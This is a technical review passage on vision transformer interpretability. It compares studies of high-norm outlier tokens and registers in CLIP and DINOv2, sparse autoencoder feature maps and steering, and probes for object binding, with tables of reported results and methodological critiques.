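| Object discovery, VOC 2007 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2012 | 40.2 → 60.0 | 44.3 → 42.0 |
| Object discovery, COCO | 26.9 → 42.0 | 31.0 → 27.9 |

Only depth estimation improved clearly in OpenCLIP. Object discovery got slightly worse, and the choice of features helps explain why it didn't improve. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the value vectors from attention for OpenCLIP and on the keys for DINOv2. Without registers, OpenCLIP's outliers were clearly visible as background spots in its keys and queries, but not in its values. The value matrix seems to cancel the component that makes an outlier large.

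This matters for the patch contributions in the previous section, which depend on values as well as attention weights. If the value matrix removes most of what is unusual about an outlier, the outlier can get a large attention weight from the class token and still contribute little to it. The outlier would then look more important in an attention map than it is, and the contribution $c_j$ would be the better measure. But Darcet and colleagues based the observation on visual inspection and left explaining it to later work.

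It may not hold for OpenAI's own weights. Chen and colleagues still found many artefacts in the value vectors of OpenAI's ViT-B/16, so they added registers to it without training it from scratch. They ran a frozen copy of the model on shifted and mirrored versions of an image, then aligned and averaged the outputs. Averaging removes artefacts because they don't move with the picture. They then trained a second copy, with registers added and most of its weights frozen, to reproduce the average. This raised MaskCLIP's average score over eight segmentation benchmarks from 32.2 to 41.9. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the registers, because averaging had already cleaned the training target.

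### Testing the 2023 claims on other encoders

In March 2026, Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the single-token probes on several encoders. The table combines their ImageNet results with those of Darcet and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues took their "ordinary" token from the centre of the image.

| Encoder and study | Ordinary patch token | Outlier token | Class token |
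|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant, Darcet and colleagues | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| DINOv2-giant, Baxevanakis and colleagues | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues | 73.3% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B, Baxevanakis and colleagues | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DINOv2-S, Baxevanakis and colleagues | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |

OpenCLIP's outliers therefore reveal more about the whole image than its ordinary patch tokens, by about 10 points. DINOv2-S is a useful control because it has no real outliers. The tokens that the top-2% rule picks there are barely better than the rest.

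The two studies of DINOv2-giant report similar accuracy for outlier tokens but differ by almost 16 points on ordinary tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained their classifiers on 200,000 images, a fraction of ImageNet, which may have lowered accuracy more for tokens whose category information is harder to extract. The size of the outliers' advantage on ImageNet therefore depends heavily on the setup, though outliers do better in both studies.

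The position probe gave a less clear result for CLIP. In OpenCLIP-B it found the exact position of 6.8% of ordinary tokens and 8.2% of outliers, the reverse of the pattern in DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues still count this model as support for the 2023 claim, because the probe's guesses were further from the correct position on average for outliers (6.38 against 3.87). That is worse than the 5.35 it would have scored by always guessing the centre of the image. The higher exact accuracy for outliers could come from their clustering at a few positions, which a probe can learn to guess.

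A simpler reading is that by the last layer, none of CLIP's patch tokens hold much information about their position. This fits Schaumlöffel and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that position becomes unreadable in the late layers of LLaVA's encoder. If so, a position probe on CLIP's output can't show what information outliers in particular have lost. The pixel probe does show a loss specific to outliers, with an error 72% higher on OpenCLIP-B's outliers than on the model's ordinary tokens.

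Two other claims from 2023 are too broad. Model size alone doesn't determine whether outliers form, since OpenCLIP-B has at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. A large norm also doesn't always indicate global content. In PVT-b2, a transformer that reduces the resolution of its grid in stages, a probe predicted the position of high-norm tokens with 100% accuracy, compared with 38% for the others, and the high-norm tokens were worse for classification. In an unfamiliar architecture, the norm can therefore only suggest which tokens to test for global information.

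### The neurons that create outliers

A probe can detect global information in outliers, but not how they form or whether the encoder needs them. Jiang and colleagues answered much of this by finding the neurons that produce the outliers. They tracked the largest patch-token norm in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 after each attention step and each MLP, over 1,000 images. The norm jumped after the layer 6 MLP (counting from zero), and the class token's attention to the outliers rose only afterwards.

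A neuron here is one entry in the MLP's hidden layer. If $a_{ik}$ is the activation of neuron $k$ on token $i$, and $d_k$ is the learned vector that the neuron writes, the MLP adds

$$m_i = \sum_k a_{ik}\, d_k + b$$

Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 had consistently high activations on the outliers. To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues take all neurons in the layers before outliers appear, average each one's activation over all outlier positions in many images, and keep the ten with the highest averages. These neurons' vectors $d_k$ have large entries in the same few dimensions, so together they can make a token's vector very long. DINOv2-L works similarly, with fewer than 25 neurons in layer 17.

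The researchers then moved the outliers. For each of these "register neurons", they copied its highest activation to a token $t$ of their choice and set it to zero everywhere else:

$$a'_{tk} = \max_i a_{ik}, \qquad a'_{ik} = 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq t$$

The chosen token became the outlier and drew the class token's attention, wherever it was in the image. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' activations. The effect therefore depends on the vectors that the register neurons write, not only on large activations.

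The best evidence of what happens to a patch's own content in CLIP comes from an experiment on misleading text. OpenAI's CLIP often misclassifies an object when the name of a different object is written on it. The written word caused the model to misclassify 50.5% of about 1,000 such photographs. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches that contained the text, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%). Turning a patch into an outlier therefore removed its local content from the summary. If the encoder had first passed the word on to other tokens, the model should still have misclassified the objects.

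The same intervention can move outliers out of the image patches. Jiang and colleagues append an extra token, initially all zeros, and move the activations to it. This "test-time register" requires no training.

| Task | OpenCLIP, before → after | DINOv2-L, before → after | DINOv2-L with trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 77.4% → 77.5% | 86.3% → 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Segmentation on ADE20k (mIoU) | 40.2 → 40.3 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 49.1 |
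| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.603 → 0.595 | 0.387 → 0.378 | 0.382 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2007 | 30.8 → 30.9 | 32.2 → 53.8 | 56.2 |
| Object mask from the class token's attention (mIoU) | 34.7 → 40.0 | 38.3 → 38.9 | 33.9 |

CLIP's patch tokens again gain almost nothing on segmentation or object discovery. The class token's attention map overlaps more with the object once the outliers no longer draw attention to the background, but the share of correctly labelled pixels falls from 76.0% to 74.2%.

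Jiang and colleagues also tried the method on a vision-language model, LLaVA-Llama-3-8B. They identified 100 register neurons among about 100,000 in its CLIP encoder and moved their activations to an added token. They did not pass this token to the language model, which therefore no longer received the outliers. The average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no benchmark changed by more than 0.8 points. The language model's attention to the remaining visual tokens became cleaner. Neo and colleagues also found little effect when they removed high-norm visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5.

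### Storage or a place to put attention

The encoder itself needs outliers. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%. With the test-time register, it stayed at 71.3% for ViT-B/16. These results don't show whether the encoder also needs the information stored in the outliers.

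Attention weights must add up to one, so a head's attention must go to some token even when none holds useful information. A token that always looks the same to the attention step and adds almost nothing could receive this attention for any image. In support of this explanation, Jiang and colleagues report that a bias added to the attention step can produce the same effect as an outlier token. They also merged four trained DINOv2 registers into one artificial token by keeping the most extreme value in each dimension. The resulting updates to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the originals, so large activations explain most, but not all, of what the registers do.

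The probes support the storage explanation, at least for DINOv2. Jiang and colleagues' test-time register starts as zeros, yet a probe on its final value identifies the ImageNet category with 84.5% accuracy. However, the register could have gathered this information by attending to the other tokens, as any token does, and later layers might not use it.

We could distinguish between the explanations for CLIP by adding a test-time register and, in the later layers, replacing its state with the average over many images. If accuracy stayed at 71.3%, the encoder would need only a constant token to attend to. If accuracy fell, the later layers must depend on the register's information about the particular image.

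Studies also disagreed over whether outliers vary between images. Haoqi Wang, Tong Zhang and Mathieu Salzmann argued in 2024 that they don't, because outliers from different images have almost identical vectors. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) found the same similarity in the registers of DINOv2-giant, where the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. The similarity was this high because of a few enormous entries, just as a few channels dominate the residual in CLIP. The layer normalisation before attention scales these entries down, and the value matrix can give them little or no weight, so the differences between images can still reach other tokens. The probe of Darcet and colleagues could also give the large entries little or no weight, which explains how the two studies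 came to opposite conclusions about similar tokens.

### When the summary stops depending on the patches

Moving outliers into registers makes attention maps cleaner, but Lappe and Giese show that the clean maps can be misleading. People usually read the class token's attention map as a picture of where the summary comes from. With registers, the attention output for the class token has two parts:

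$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

The attention map displays only the weights in the left-hand sum. Lappe and Giese restricted the last layer's attention to either the patches or the registers, and compared each result with the normal output using CKA, the similarity measure that Raghu and colleagues used. In DINOv2's small and base models, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the large and giant models, the patches alone no longer matched it well, and in the giant model the registers alone gave the closer match. For one photograph, the giant model's attention map looked clean, but the patches' part of the output was almost unrelated in direction to the whole output, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. Not every image is as extreme.

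Removing the registers doesn't solve the problem. In DINOv2-giant without registers, the class token has in effect become a register itself. Its state is already close to final before the last layer, which makes only small corrections to what passes through the residual connection.

This is compatible with the finding by Gandelsman and colleagues that CLIP's summary depends on direct contributions from patches in the last four layers. They studied CLIP and summed over several layers, while Lappe and Giese studied DINOv2 and looked mainly at the last one. Both findings would hold if the class token gathered its information from patches in layers 21 to 23. Nobody in these studies ran the patches-only test on CLIP, though it would be easy.

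### Global meaning or background texture

Recent papers give different accounts of what kind of information the outliers hold. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that vision transformers use irrelevant background patches as shortcuts to represent what the whole image shows. They attribute this to the combination of attention across all patches and training signals that describe only the whole image. On this account, outliers are a symptom, and registers don't remove the cause. Their alternative to registers changes which patch features enter the class token, and they report improvements on 12 benchmarks for encoders trained with labels, text or images alone.

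In October 2026, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, came to a different conclusion. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each token as a sum of a few learned features, on register tokens and on high-norm patch tokens from DINOv2. A vision-language model then described the patches on which each feature was most active. Register features mostly matched high-level concepts, while outlier features matched background, structure and texture. The researchers also switched off the five most active features and measured how much the model's patch representations changed:

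| Features switched off | Drop in similarity, five most active | Drop in similarity, five least active |
|---|---|---|
| Register tokens | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| Outlier tokens | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times more important than outlier features, but their choice of model undermines this. They used DINOv2-small, where neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers, and treated the tokens with the top 2.37% of norms at layer 8 as outliers. That percentage is the share of real outliers in DINOv2-giant. In DINOv2-small, this selects ordinary tokens with the largest norms, so it is unsurprising that they describe their own patches and that the model can do without them.

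The register result could also be explained by the model losing a place to put attention, which seems to fit the evidence better than the loss of particular concepts. Switching off the least active features did almost as much damage as switching off the most active ones, so the damage can't depend on what the features mean. Replacing one register with its average hardly changed the similarity, but replacing a second one lowered it by about 0.5.

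Even in a model with real outliers, descriptions of single patches would be biased towards texture. For example, an outlier over a lawn might contain the information that the picture shows a dog, but the patch at its position shows only grass, so the vision-language model would describe the feature as grass. It would be fairer to describe whole images and use ordinary tokens from equally plain patches as a control. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend beyond one layer of the small model. In CLIP, which has real outliers, *Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for the features that carry global information in outlier tokens.

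## Splitting tokens into features and mapping where they occur

A probe can find only the information its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder, which Varma and colleagues applied to DINOv2, needs no labels because it learns its features from directions that recur in the tokens. It processes each token separately, so we can also map where in the image each feature is active.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

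Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an autoencoder called PatchSAE on CLIP's tokens. For a token $z$, it computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}\!\left(W_E^{\top}(z-b_D)+b_E\right), \qquad \hat z = W_D^{\top} h + b_D$$

The encoder matrix $W_E$ turns the 768 entries of a ViT-B/16 token into 49,152 activations, and the ReLU step sets the negative ones to zero. Each feature has one direction in the decoder matrix $W_D$, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the activations. Training minimises

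$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z - z\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Lim and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for autoencoders trained on the class token of ViT-L/14. With $\lambda = 0$, the error was almost zero, but an average of 17,571 features were active, far more than the 1,024 numbers in the token itself. With $\lambda = 0.00008$, 29 features were active. Making $\lambda$ ten times larger reduced that to fewer than six and raised the error from 0.0026 to 0.0069. The number of active features therefore depends partly on the training settings, so it can be meaningfully compared between models only if those settings match.

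*Beyond Semantics* sets the number of active features directly by keeping only the 30 × $n$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ tokens. It measures reconstruction error as the squared error divided by the variance of the tokens, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than using the average token every time. Squared error gives long vectors more weight, so a few outliers can dominate training. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids this by first subtracting the average token and scaling every token to length one.

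A small reconstruction error can still remove information the model depends on. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLP outputs of ViT-B/32 with reconstructions. In the second block, the reconstruction explained 82% of the variance, and CLIP's classification loss rose from 3.41 to 4.52. In the sixth block, it explained only 77%, but the loss rose only to 3.47.

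Checking the model's output as well as the error is therefore useful, provided the check can detect damage. Joseph and colleagues report that another set of autoencoders recovers the loss perfectly at every layer, even where up to 32% of the variance is missing. But the intact model's loss in that test was 6.76, close to the 6.91 of uniform guessing among 1,000 classes, so there was little performance to lose.

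### Comparing a feature's map with an object's outline

Suppose the dog covers 36 of the image's 576 patches. We run the encoder, take all patch tokens at one layer, apply the autoencoder to each, and record the activation $h_i[s]$ of one feature $s$ at every patch $i$. Arranged in a 24 × 24 grid, these numbers are the feature's map. With $o_i = 1$ for object tokens and 0 for all others, the share of the activation that lies on the dog is

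$$F_s = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, h_i[s]}{\sum_i h_i[s]}$$

A feature that is equally active on every token scores 36/576, or about 6%. A feature that is active only at the dog's nose scores 100%, so we also need to measure the share of object tokens on which the feature is active, or the overlap between the thresholded map and the mask.

Among 49,152 features, some will match almost any outline by chance, so researchers should select the feature on one set of images and score it on another that includes images without dogs.

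Lim and colleagues made such maps from the output of the eleventh of ViT-B/16's 12 layers. They multiplied each image patch by the feature's activation, which leaves only the relevant patches visible. In two photographs of hens that differed in style and background, one feature was active over the hen in both, while features for "yellow" and "net" each appeared in only one. This evidence for localisation consists of examples, so we can't tell from it how well an average feature matches an object's mask.

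### What PatchSAE found before and after adaptation

To work out what a feature represents, Lim and colleagues looked at the images where its average activation over all patches was highest. This favours images in which the feature covers a large area, so an image of a small dog may be left out even if the feature is very active on the dog. They also measured how evenly a feature's activation was spread over ImageNet's labels. Features concentrated on few labels tended to represent a specific class, and some of the more widely spread ones represented a style. Many features that were rarely and weakly active had no recognisable meaning. Other features were active both for a thing, such as Christmas, and for its written name.

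The features Lim and colleagues found varied by layer. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top features in layer 2 were hard to interpret, those in layers 5 and 8 matched the bridge's triangular shape, and those in layer 11 matched the bridge itself.

Replacing layer 11's output with the reconstruction lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%. Lim and colleagues then switched off the features most often active for each class, which lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of random features, or of features common to the whole dataset.

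They used the same autoencoder to study MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding a few trained tokens to both the image and text networks while keeping CLIP's weights frozen. For each class, they counted how many of the most active features were the same before and after adaptation. The table covers the classes MaPLe was trained on.

| Task | Features active before and after | Only before | Only after | Accuracy, CLIP → MaPLe |
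|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% → 73.8% |
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% → 88.1% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% → 75.2% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% → 73.1% |

On the flower task, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the most active features barely changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly creates new links between existing features and class names. This is plausible because MaPLe also changes the text vectors for those names. EuroSAT is the clearest exception among the 11 tasks. However, the counts may miss some new content, because an autoencoder trained on the original CLIP may have no feature for something that only the adapted model represents.

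### Features that are active away from their cause

Attention mixes the tokens before they reach the autoencoder, so the patch where a feature is active may not be the patch that caused the activation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced each activation back through a CLIP ViT-L/14 to the input patches that contributed most to it. One feature, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but its activation was traced to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature appeared only when pills occurred together with a frowning face.

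To test the tracing, they started from a blank image and inserted patches in order of importance. The feature's activation returned faster when they ranked patches by traced contribution than by activation. They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features that activated away from the patches that caused them were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. With 100 features, that figure has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points, and the judgements were subjective. Still, it suggests that most features in CLIP's late layers activate near the evidence for them.

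Displacement is more systematic in DINOv2. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on a DINOv2 model with registers. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active across the image except on the animal. Masking the animal made the feature disappear. A map of this "Elsewhere" feature would look like a background detector and have an $F_s$ near zero, although the feature carries information about the animal. Painting out the object, the control suggested earlier for probes and text maps, would distinguish it from a true background feature, which would remain active.

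### Measuring whether a feature is local or global

Tracing every activation takes a lot of computation, and inspecting features by hand is impractical when there are many. *Beyond Semantics* proposes an automatic score for what it calls a feature's information scope, or how large an area the feature draws on. The method shifts the image slightly and checks whether the feature stays on the same content.

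For each feature, *Beyond Semantics* takes the five images that activate it most and enlarges each by one patch in both directions. It then cuts out two crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share a grid of $(p-1) \times (p-1)$ patches with identical pixels, where $p$ is the number of patches per side, but those patches now have different positions and slightly different surroundings. The feature has one map for each crop, $M_1$ and $M_2$, which the method scales to sum to one. The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) is

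$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \frac{\text{EMD}\!\left(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\right)}{(p-1)\sqrt{2}}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the smallest average distance that activation has to move to turn one map into the other. Dividing it by the diagonal of the grid makes the distances comparable across encoders.

Most features form a peak at low scores, with smaller peaks at higher scores. The cutoffs between the low peak and the higher ones are 0.14 for ViT-B/16, 0.20 for ViT-L/14 and 0.13 for the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14. A feature counts as global if its activation moves by at least about 2.6 patches in ViT-B/16, or 4.2 in the other two encoders, after a shift of one patch. By this rule, *Beyond Semantics* classes 29% of features as global in ViT-B/16, 15% in ViT-L/14 and 32% in the 336-pixel version.

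The next table gives the average activation of each group on ordinary tokens and on outliers.

| Encoder | Global features, ordinary → outlier tokens | Local features, ordinary → outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1.7 → 83.5 | 31.5 → 10.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.7 → 171.6 | 52.4 → 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 8.9 → 173.7 | 50.9 → 89.3 |

Outliers have long vectors, so larger activations are unsurprising. The drop in local features is more informative, because it fits the view that an outlier loses its patch's own content. But the drop doesn't occur in the 336-pixel encoder used in LLaVA-1.5. *Beyond Semantics* suggests that outliers in that encoder share local features with ordinary background patches.

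The study then subtracted each group's part of the reconstruction from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes on what remained. Each cell gives the scores with all features, without global features, and without local features.

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation on ADE20k (mIoU) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8 / 75.5 / 64.9 | 25.9 / 26.0 / 11.7 | 0.884 / 0.862 / 0.948 |
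| ViT-L/14 | 80.8 / 81.3 / 78.3 | 26.7 / 26.4 / 13.9 | 0.803 / 0.799 / 0.888 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 80.7 / 82.1 / 82.9 | 24.9 / 24.0 / 15.5 | 0.806 / 0.789 / 0.883 |

Segmentation depends on the local features, and *Beyond Semantics* found the same in DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP 2. Part of the damage from removing them may reflect how much was removed, since the local group is much larger. The classification results are harder to interpret because removing either group improved accuracy in the 336-pixel encoder, so an improvement can't mean that the removed features were useless. The depth probe also received the unaltered class token, which could replace lost global information.

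The score measures whether a feature stays in place, so a low score is weak evidence that the feature depends only on its own patch. A feature tied to one cell of the grid would move by exactly one diagonal step and score $1/(p-1)$, which is between 0.04 and 0.08 for these encoders. It would count as local even if it had nothing to do with the patch's content. An "Elsewhere" feature would probably count as local too, because a shift of one patch barely changes a map that covers most of the background.

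### Changing a feature to change the output

Maps and scores describe when a feature is active, but an active feature may not affect the model's output. Joseph and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/32 by setting one feature to a high value (150) on all tokens and recording how CLIP's match with each of 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score squares each word's change in probability and sums the squares, so it approaches 1 if all the probability moves to one word and 1/$n$ if it spreads evenly over $n$ words. Of 12,000 features tested in the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10. About 100, including a "dragon" feature, moved nearly all the probability to a single word.

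Individual neurons were steerable about as often as features. In samples of a quarter of each, roughly 12,000 features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while only 192 neurons reached about 50. The autoencoder's advantage is that it offers many more directions to try.

These results provide little evidence about patch tokens, because changing those tokens after the last layer can't affect CLIP's output. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers only the class token at the last block of ViT-L/14 and still improves classification on three datasets.

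Class and patch tokens also differ in how many features are active. Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features per patch token, with more near the centre of the image. The class token had very few in early layers and many more from around layer 6 or 7, which fits with it starting out the same for every image.

Interventions in the middle layers can act through patch tokens. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, blond hair misleads CLIP when it classifies gender. Joseph and colleagues switched off the features that were more active on blond people. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, or to 86.7% when they accepted small losses in other groups. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/180, so these gains probably amount to 6 and 16 images. They are also the best results from many layers and autoencoders. Switching off random features corrected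 at most two images.

The effect on misleading text was larger. Switching off 495 features in the last layer raised accuracy from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79% on three sets of photographs with a wrong word written on them. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points.

All of these interventions changed a feature everywhere at once, so they can't show where it matters. To find out, we could switch off a "dog" feature only on the dog's patches, then only on an equal number of other patches, and compare the effects on the output.

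### Different dictionaries and rare tokens

The set of features, often called a dictionary, depends on training, so it is not a fixed list of what the encoder represents. Fel and colleagues note that ordinary sparse autoencoders find different features from one run to the next. They reduce this variation by requiring each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real tokens. A larger dictionary also tends to have narrower features. If a "dog" feature splits into features for several breeds, the map of any one of them will miss most dogs.

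The choice of dictionary can change a result considerably. In the CelebA test with small losses allowed, three dictionaries trained on the same layer raised the worst group's accuracy to 86.7%, 81.1% and 79.4%. Failing to find a feature in one dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the encoder lacks it.

Rare tokens pose a different problem, since an autoencoder can reconstruct them badly without raising the average error much. For outliers, the measurements in *Beyond Semantics* seem to show the opposite:

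| Encoder | Unexplained variance, all tokens | Unexplained variance, outliers | Active features, all tokens | Active features, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 9.9% | 2.1% | 30.2 | 13.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.6% | 4.2% | 29.3 | 14.2 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 11.5% | 2.8% | 29.7 | 16.4 |

The low error on outliers may be misleading, because outliers from different images can be almost identical. Suppose an outlier is the sum of a shared vector of length 100 and an image-specific vector of length 10 at right angles to it. A single feature could reproduce just the shared vector, leaving only 1% of the squared length unexplained and giving a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, but losing all the information specific to the image.

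Darcet and colleagues trained an aircraft probe on DINOv2's outliers, and retraining it on reconstructed outliers would show whether the autoencoder keeps the information that makes outliers interesting. If the probe did much worse than on the originals, that information would be missing, and a map of the autoencoder's features couldn't show where it is.

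## Testing whether the patches of one object are marked as belonging together

If a picture contains two dogs, a sparse autoencoder's "dog" feature would be active on both, and a text map would give both the same label. Neither shows whether the encoder represents which dog a patch belongs to or only that the patch is part of a dog. Representing which patches belong to the same individual object is called binding.

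In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for binding with probes that take two patch tokens from one image and predict whether their patches lie on the same object, a relation they call IsSameObject.

### Probes that compare two tokens

Let $x$ and $y$ be two patch tokens from the same layer, and let $\sigma$ be the function that turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues compared four kinds of probe:

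- **Linear:** $\sigma(w\cdot x + w\cdot y + b)$
- **Diagonal quadratic:** $\sigma\left(\sum_k w_k x_k y_k + b\right)$
- **Low-rank quadratic:** $\sigma\left(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y + b\right)$, where $W_1$ has far fewer rows than a token has entries, and $W_2$ equals $W_1$ with the signs of some rows flipped
- **Class or identity:** $p^{\top}q$, with $p=\text{softmax}(W_c x+b)$ and $q=\text{softmax}(W_c y+b)$

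The linear probe scores each token separately and adds the scores, so it can't compare the tokens. Suppose the tokens' component along one direction is +1 on every patch of dog A and −1 on every patch of dog B.

| Pair of patches | Sum of the two values | Product of the two values |
|---|---|---|
| Both on dog A | 2 | 1 |
| Both on dog B | −2 | 1 |
| One on each dog | 0 | −1 |

The product separates the pairs perfectly, but no threshold on the sum can, because the mixed pair's sum is always halfway between those of the two matching pairs. A linear probe can still do better than chance if some kinds of patch, such as those on large walls, are usually paired with patches of the same object.

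The diagonal probe multiplies matching entries of the two tokens, so it works well only if individual entries contain information about which object a patch belongs to. The low-rank probe first projects both tokens onto a few learned directions, which can combine many entries. The class probe assigns a category to each patch and checks whether the two categories match, so it can't tell a patch of one dog from a patch of another. The identity version instead assigns each patch to one of several numbered objects.

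On DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards. This is the kind of comparison that an attention head computes, because queries and keys are linear functions of the tokens:

$$q_i^{\top}k_j = z_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,z_j$$

A head could therefore learn the probe's matrix and direct each patch's attention to the rest of its object, but this doesn't show that any head does. In a test image of cars and a boat, Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.163 and 0.201 between the probe's scores and the next layer's attention weights, so the scores account for about 3 to 4% of the variation in attention.

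They also tried a probe that used the model's own query and key matrices and trained only the bias. This probe did worse than one with a learned matrix. But the printed formula has a minus sign in front of the attention score, so a better match between two tokens lowers the predicted probability that they belong together. If the code did the same, this baseline was weaker than it should have been.

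### How much better than always answering "different"

The test used photographs from ADE20K, divided into 37 × 37 patches. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The third column below gives the share of the remaining 27.4 points that the probe gained at each encoder's best layer.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Share of the remaining gap closed | Depth of the best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
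|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| ImageNet-supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

A much simpler rule, a threshold on the distance between two DINOv2-Large tokens, reaches 77.2%, which closes 17% of the gap. MAE's learned probe does slightly worse than this rule. CLIP's accuracy is nearly the same at all layers, so which layer scores highest means little.

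The comparison may understate CLIP's performance. DINOv2 processed each 518-pixel image in one pass, while Li and colleagues cut the image into 224-pixel crops for CLIP. Tokens from different crops can't exchange information, and their position embeddings encode positions within the crop rather than in the whole image. Every model has the same 72.6% baseline, which suggests that the test included pairs from different crops. The supervised and MAE encoders seem to have had the same disadvantage.

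A probe can also reach high accuracy without binding in the strict sense, because two patches on different objects usually show different things. It can classify most of these pairs correctly by recognising grass and fur, for example. To separate object class from object identity, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2-Large, early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, middle layers separated the individual cars, and late layers grouped all the cars together.

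The network must use position to separate the identical cars, because two patches with the same pixels and the same position embedding would have equal tokens at every layer. A linear probe for position became much less accurate at layer 21 of DINOv2-Large, and Li and colleagues suggest that the late layers stop distinguishing individual cars because they discard position.

In a test with four copies of a car, the differences between matching patches formed a separate cluster for each pair of copies. Li and colleagues interpret these clusters as a compact code for object identity. But each copy is also shifted by a fixed distance, so a code for position could produce the same clusters.

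### Shuffling the binding signal in DINOv2-Large

To test whether the encoder uses the signal, Li and colleagues changed it at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where the probe worked best. They treated the part of each token that the quadratic probe responds to as that token's binding vector, and shuffled these vectors among the patches of an image. In a second experiment, they used human-drawn masks to move each patch's binding vector towards the average for its object. They retrained linear segmentation heads after each change.

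| Change at layer 18 | Category segmentation (mIoU) | Instance segmentation (mIoU) | DINO loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half of the binding vectors shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All binding vectors shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Halfway to the object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | – |

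Fully shuffling the vectors lowered scores by 20% on instance segmentation, which requires separating objects of the same category. Scores also fell by 11% on category segmentation, which doesn't require this, so the vectors probably contained some category information as well as binding information. Replacing each vector with its object's average improved instance segmentation but slightly lowered category segmentation, which supports a specific role in binding. However, the masks used for averaging also provided some information about which patches belonged together.

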